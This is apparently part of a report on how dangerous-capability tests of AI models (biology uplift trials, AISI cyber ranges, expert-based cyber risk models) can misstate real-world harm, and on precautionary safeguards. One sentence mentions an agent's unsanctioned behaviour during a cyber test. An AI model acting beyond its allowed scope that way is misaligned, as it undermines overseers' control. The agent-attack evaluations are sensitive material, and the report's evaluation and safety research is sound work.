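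In the example above, the developer forecast a probability of 2% for the most dangerous of 100,000 chat queries. Suppose the developer then uses the model in a coding agent, where one query in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance of causing a harmful output. If the probabilities grow at the same rate as before, the most dangerous of 100,000 coding queries has an 18.5% chance of causing one, so the chat forecast has an evaluation bias of −16.5 percentage points. Testing a million chat queries would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

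Even a small share of new queries can make the forecast inaccurate. If coding makes up only 1% of the 100,000 queries, there are 1,000 coding queries, and the most dangerous one probably has around a 5% chance of leading to a harmful response.

Correcting the developer's forecast with errors measured in other domains could make it worse. In one of the two studies, most forecasts for machine-written queries about dangerous substances were too high, while in the other, forecasts for real toxic messages were too low for every model. Applying the first study's correction to the second would have lowered forecasts that were already too low. The studies also differ in their models and in what they count as harm, so it is unclear which difference reversed the direction of the error.

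More efficient sampling does not solve this problem either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in steps. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, searches for more prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If three steps each keep the top tenth, and 30% of the last group cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. This can take as few as 200 queries. But a program builds the prompts from words and word fragments in another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially when that model changed. Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations do start from real use, but they can't measure very rare behaviour.

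Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small beta test, but caution that attackers may adapt to the model. The coding agent's developer could collect 1,000 queries in a supervised pilot and fit a new line to them. It could then forecast how many more queries the agent can handle before the risk becomes unacceptable, and update the line as new queries arrive.

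## Biology and cyber: from dangerous-capability scores to real-world effect

Most tests of dangerous capabilities leave out obstacles that stand between a model's output and real harm. A person who wants to make a virus has to carry out the model's instructions in a laboratory, and an agent that attacks a company has to get past the company's defences. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how much of a test result carries over to the real world.

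### Novices on paper and in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a 2026 post by METR. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used 322-question test of this kind. Experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, biology novices with a model scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The gap between the novices and the models alone may be partly because the latter were newer, but it resembles the gap between chatbots and their users in the medical study.

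*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on several such question sets and some programming tasks. Novices did up to about four times as well with mid-2025 models as without them, and sometimes did better than experts. From these results alone, one would expect models to help novices a great deal in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the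 staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table also shows what experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
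| Core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post from the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that people with models succeed 1.4 times as often at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

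### How far off the predictions were

The forecasts were predictions of the share of novices who would produce a virus, so subtracting the laboratory result from them gives their bias. For the group with models, that bias was 27.0 − 5.2 = +21.8 percentage points. The same subtraction doesn't work for a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, because that score is the share of questions answered correctly.

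Part of this error is unrelated to AI, because the forecasters also overestimated the internet group's success rate by 5.4 points. They expected models to add 15 points, but the observed difference was −1.4, with an approximate 95% interval from −9 to +6, which excludes their forecast. However, they also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore shows that they greatly underestimated how hard the work is, but not that they were wrong about how much models help in relative terms. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

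The gain was up to four times on the question sets but an estimated 1.4 times in the laboratory, where even the upper end of the interval is well below four. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because a ratio depends on how well people do without help. For example, 55.3% of the internet group could grow cells, so no amount of help could raise the ratio for that task above 1.81.

Hong and colleagues' records suggest at least three error sources:

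- The models were sometimes wrong. In the DNA task, they often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises, also found frequent incorrect advice.
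- Participants may not have got the best out of the models. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells.
- Some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

These sources will change at different speeds. A better model may correct the wrong sequences without improving users' manual skills. The trial measured only the sources' combined effect, so it doesn't show how sensitive the bias is to each one, which we would use to predict the bias for another model.

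### Later models and a newer trial

The participants started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences.

Automation could also remove the need for manual skill. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Few novices have access to such a laboratory, but the trial provides no evidence about those who do.

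Other features of the trial made the work easier than in reality. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It is therefore unclear whether the 5.2% would be too high or too low for a real attempt with a 2026 model.

A newer trial adds little evidence. The developer of an AI model called Beam asked novices to plan, but not carry out, the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The report describes this conclusion as limited because of the small sample and a significant outlier, but these problems are serious enough that it should not have drawn one. Comparing two models also can't by itself show how much either adds to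 an internet search.

Even a large trial with current models would not show how much laboratory success raises the risk of actual harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts, which is useful to a policymaker but doesn't show that the estimates are right.

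### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber test can include more of the real task because evaluators can build a network for an agent to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the agent must steal data from a company's protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing login details and moving from one machine to another. The agent can process up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in one attempt.

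AISI reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. The 95% intervals run from 26% to 88% for six successes in ten and from 7% to 65% for three. The results therefore show that the models can complete these attacks, but not how reliably they can do so or which model is better.

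The ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and actions that would set off an alarm have no consequences. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. AISI's ranges still lacked defenders and penalties for alerts when it later compared open and closed models.

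A small chance of detection at each step can greatly lower the success rate of a long attack. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts at a 32-step attack on an undefended range, but in a real network each step has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alert that ends the attack. The agent then has a 0.99³² = 72% chance of going undetected, so its success rate falls to 43%. If the chance of an alert is 5% per step, the success rate falls to 12%. The evaluation bias is therefore +17 or +48 points, and evaluators can't tell which unless they add defenders to the range.

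Other omissions could instead make the test understate what an attacker can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better. A skilled person could also guide the agent past the step where it gets stuck.

Real incidents can't easily supply the missing success rate. AISI's publications page lists a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber test, followed by changes to the security of its evaluations. Such incidents prove that something can happen outside the intended test, but to calculate a success rate, evaluators would also need to count failed attempts, which often go unnoticed.

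### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the organisation SaferAI, calculate how much economic damage attackers would do with AI of a given ability. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

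They divide the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step in the model, so the total is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

An attack with four required steps, given invented success probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, succeeds 16.8% of the time. If AI raises the first step's probability to 75%, the attack's success rate rises by half, to 25.2%.

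Murray and colleagues start the calculation from a baseline without useful AI, which they take from past attacks and expert review. They then need to know how each factor changes with an AI model's score on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They rank the tasks by difficulty and describe a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve.

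No data connect these tasks to attackers' success, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They approached 43 and recruited nine, who worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts imagined that attackers had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. Ten factors and five levels of ability require 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

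A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by drawing values from distributions fitted to them, as in Hills's method for expert judgements. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get the annual damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, aims to support claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year".

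At the time, the best AI models could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. With these models, the estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task. No single factor caused most of the increase across the scenarios.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts gave a reason, which was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the fitted distribution has a mean of

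(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 21 has a mean of 5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but lowers the highest value to 3, the mean falls to 2. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from the method.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and because the risk model multiplies the factors, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were not always reliable either, as one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

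Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Experts have to allow for the difference between the benchmarks and real attacks when they turn a score into a probability, so most of the evaluation bias enters at this step. In the biology trial, the closest thing to a held-out test of such judgements, the forecast for the group with AI models was five times too high. That forecast came from different experts on a different subject, but the error is a reason to give expert estimates wide intervals.

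Forecasters can also estimate the final outcome directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked them to do this for several outcomes, including financial losses from cybercrime. Forecasters can then allow for reactions that the chain leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals and victims improving their defences. However, two forecasters who disagree about the total may have imagined quite different attacks. It makes sense to ask for both kinds of estimate, because a chain shows which step forecasters disagree about and a direct forecast can reveal that the whole chain is implausible.

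*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same approach for biology, but notes that biology experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened, while cyber experts can consult decades of incident data.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with a few steps changes little, because seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success will all succeed less than 1% of the time. That is correct for one attempt, but if AI made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all seven would rise by a factor of 10.5, to about 8%. Whether gains multiply like this is an open question. In the laboratory trial, multiplying three gains of 1.4 would give 2.7, but the trial's statistical model estimated a gain of 1.3 for the core tasks together. Multiplying an average gain can mislead because the gains varied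 between tasks and people who are good at one task tend to be good at others.

### One uncertain factor in a chain

Suppose a developer expects criminals to attempt a particular cyberattack with its model 100 times in a year. In the developer's test, the model succeeds 5% of the time. The developer judges that real networks are harder than the test, so it multiplies the test result by a transfer factor of 0.4. It therefore expects 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 successful attacks. This is a success rate of 2%, compared with 5% in the test, so the estimated evaluation bias is +3 percentage points.

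All three inputs are uncertain:

| | Median | Uncertainty | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | factor of 3 | 33 to 300 |
| Success rate on the test | 5% | factor of 3 | 1.7% to 15% |
| Transfer factor | 0.4 | factor of 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

If each input follows a lognormal distribution, its logarithm follows a normal one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent terms in a sum add up. The uncertainty factor of the result is therefore

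exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) = 5.5

The median is still 2, and the 90% range runs from 2/5.5 to 2 × 5.5, or from 0.36 to 11 successful attacks.

It is optimistic to assume that the transfer factor is known to within a factor of 2 for a network that nobody has tested. If it is uncertain by a factor of 10, the same formula gives a combined uncertainty factor of 16, and the range becomes 0.12 to 32. The transfer factor then accounts for (ln 10)² / ((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²) = 69% of the variance of the logarithm, up from 17%.

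The developer would therefore learn more by measuring the transfer factor than by repeating the test. Repeating the test until the 5% is exact would narrow the range only to between 0.16 and 26. An experiment, perhaps with defenders added to the simulated network, that estimated the transfer factor to within a factor of 2 would bring the range back to between 0.36 and 11.

The wider uncertainty also makes the dangerous kind of bias more likely. If the true transfer factor is above 1, attackers do better in reality than the model did in the test. The probability of this is 1.5% with an uncertainty factor of 2, but 26% with a factor of 10. The mean number of successful attacks rises too, from 3.4 to 8.3, although the median does not change, because the distribution stretches much further upwards than downwards. (In about 0.6% of cases, the wider distributions imply a success rate above 100%.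 Capping it at 100% reduces the mean to 7.7.)

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but criminals probably make more attempts if attacks work. If the logarithms of the number of attempts and the transfer factor have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to 0.08 to 49.

### How developers allow for the gap

Developers' reports in 2026 rely more on judgement than on calculations like this one. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta uses biology tests to assess two catastrophic outcomes defined in its safety framework. The tests range from public questions to private ones about work that leads directly to harmful agents or close substitutes for them. Questions that resemble the dangerous work narrow the gap between test scores and real-world effect, but the report acknowledges that the tests do not cover all the capabilities that could help someone in practice.

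The Beam report treats its trial of novices as one piece of evidence in an overall assessment of risk, not as a measure of real-world capability. This is reasonable for such a small trial. However, an outsider can't check such an assessment unless the developer also explains how much weight it gave each piece of evidence and which result would have changed the decision.

Precautionary classification deals with the gap by having developers apply the safeguards for a dangerous model unless the evidence shows that they are unnecessary. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. They did not have to estimate the size of the effect to decide this.

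A numerical margin would require such an estimate. Nuclear engineers subtract an allowance for the uncertainty of the bias from their safety limit, and an AI developer could do the equivalent by comparing the upper end of the range with a limit. Suppose the developer in the example accepts at most 15 successful attacks a year. The best estimate is 2 with either transfer factor, but the model passes with the better-known factor, where the upper end is 11, and fails with the uncertain one, where it is 32. The developer could then add safeguards or measure the transfer factor. The method is reliable only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, and a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to understate it.

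### Whether an unknown bias should count as dangerous

The main argument for precaution is that a developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later but can't undo a pandemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that if many malicious people gain easy access to a way of killing millions, sooner or later one of them will use it. When harm is this large, the upper end of the range matters more than the median, and uncertainty about the transfer factor raises the expected harm, as it did in the example.

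The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. If safeguards had to wait for a trial of each model, they would usually come too late.

However, in the best available measurement, novices with models did much worse than forecasters expected, so the forecasts erred toward overstating the danger. Transformer says that the gravest warnings rest on limited evidence and that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, because few people want to carry one out and those who do rarely have the skills. Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise says that it remains substantially uncertain how much AI's biological capabilities increase real-world risk.

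"We cannot rule it out" is also a weak standard. A small study can rule out almost nothing, and even a test with no failures is consistent with some rate of harm. If every unknown bias counts as dangerous, a harmless model with a poor test gets the same classification as a dangerous one. The resulting restrictions hinder people with legitimate uses, such as biologists working on vaccines and security teams looking for flaws in their own software. The International AI Safety Report identifies this conflict between preventing misuse and allowing beneficial science as a central difficulty.

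These objections are good reasons to limit precaution, but not to assume that the bias is zero or favourable. The laboratory trial's interval is still consistent with models more than doubling novices' success at a typical task, and the trial tested models from mid-2025. Precaution is easiest to defend when a mistake would be irreversible and the safeguard affects few legitimate users. A filter on detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus meets these conditions much better than a ban on all questions about virology.

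The case is weaker for ordinary cybercrime. Most attacks cause damage that victims can repair, and incident data can show within months whether a forecast was too low. A developer can release a capability gradually, compare the observed harm with the forecast and adjust the safeguards. But if an attack shuts down a hospital or a power grid, people may die before anyone can learn from the data.

Anyone who makes a precautionary classification should also state what evidence would end it. For the developer in the example, this could be a test on a defended network that brings the upper end of the range below 15 attacks. In biology, it could be a trial with current models, enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, and tasks easy enough that more than 6% of people complete them.
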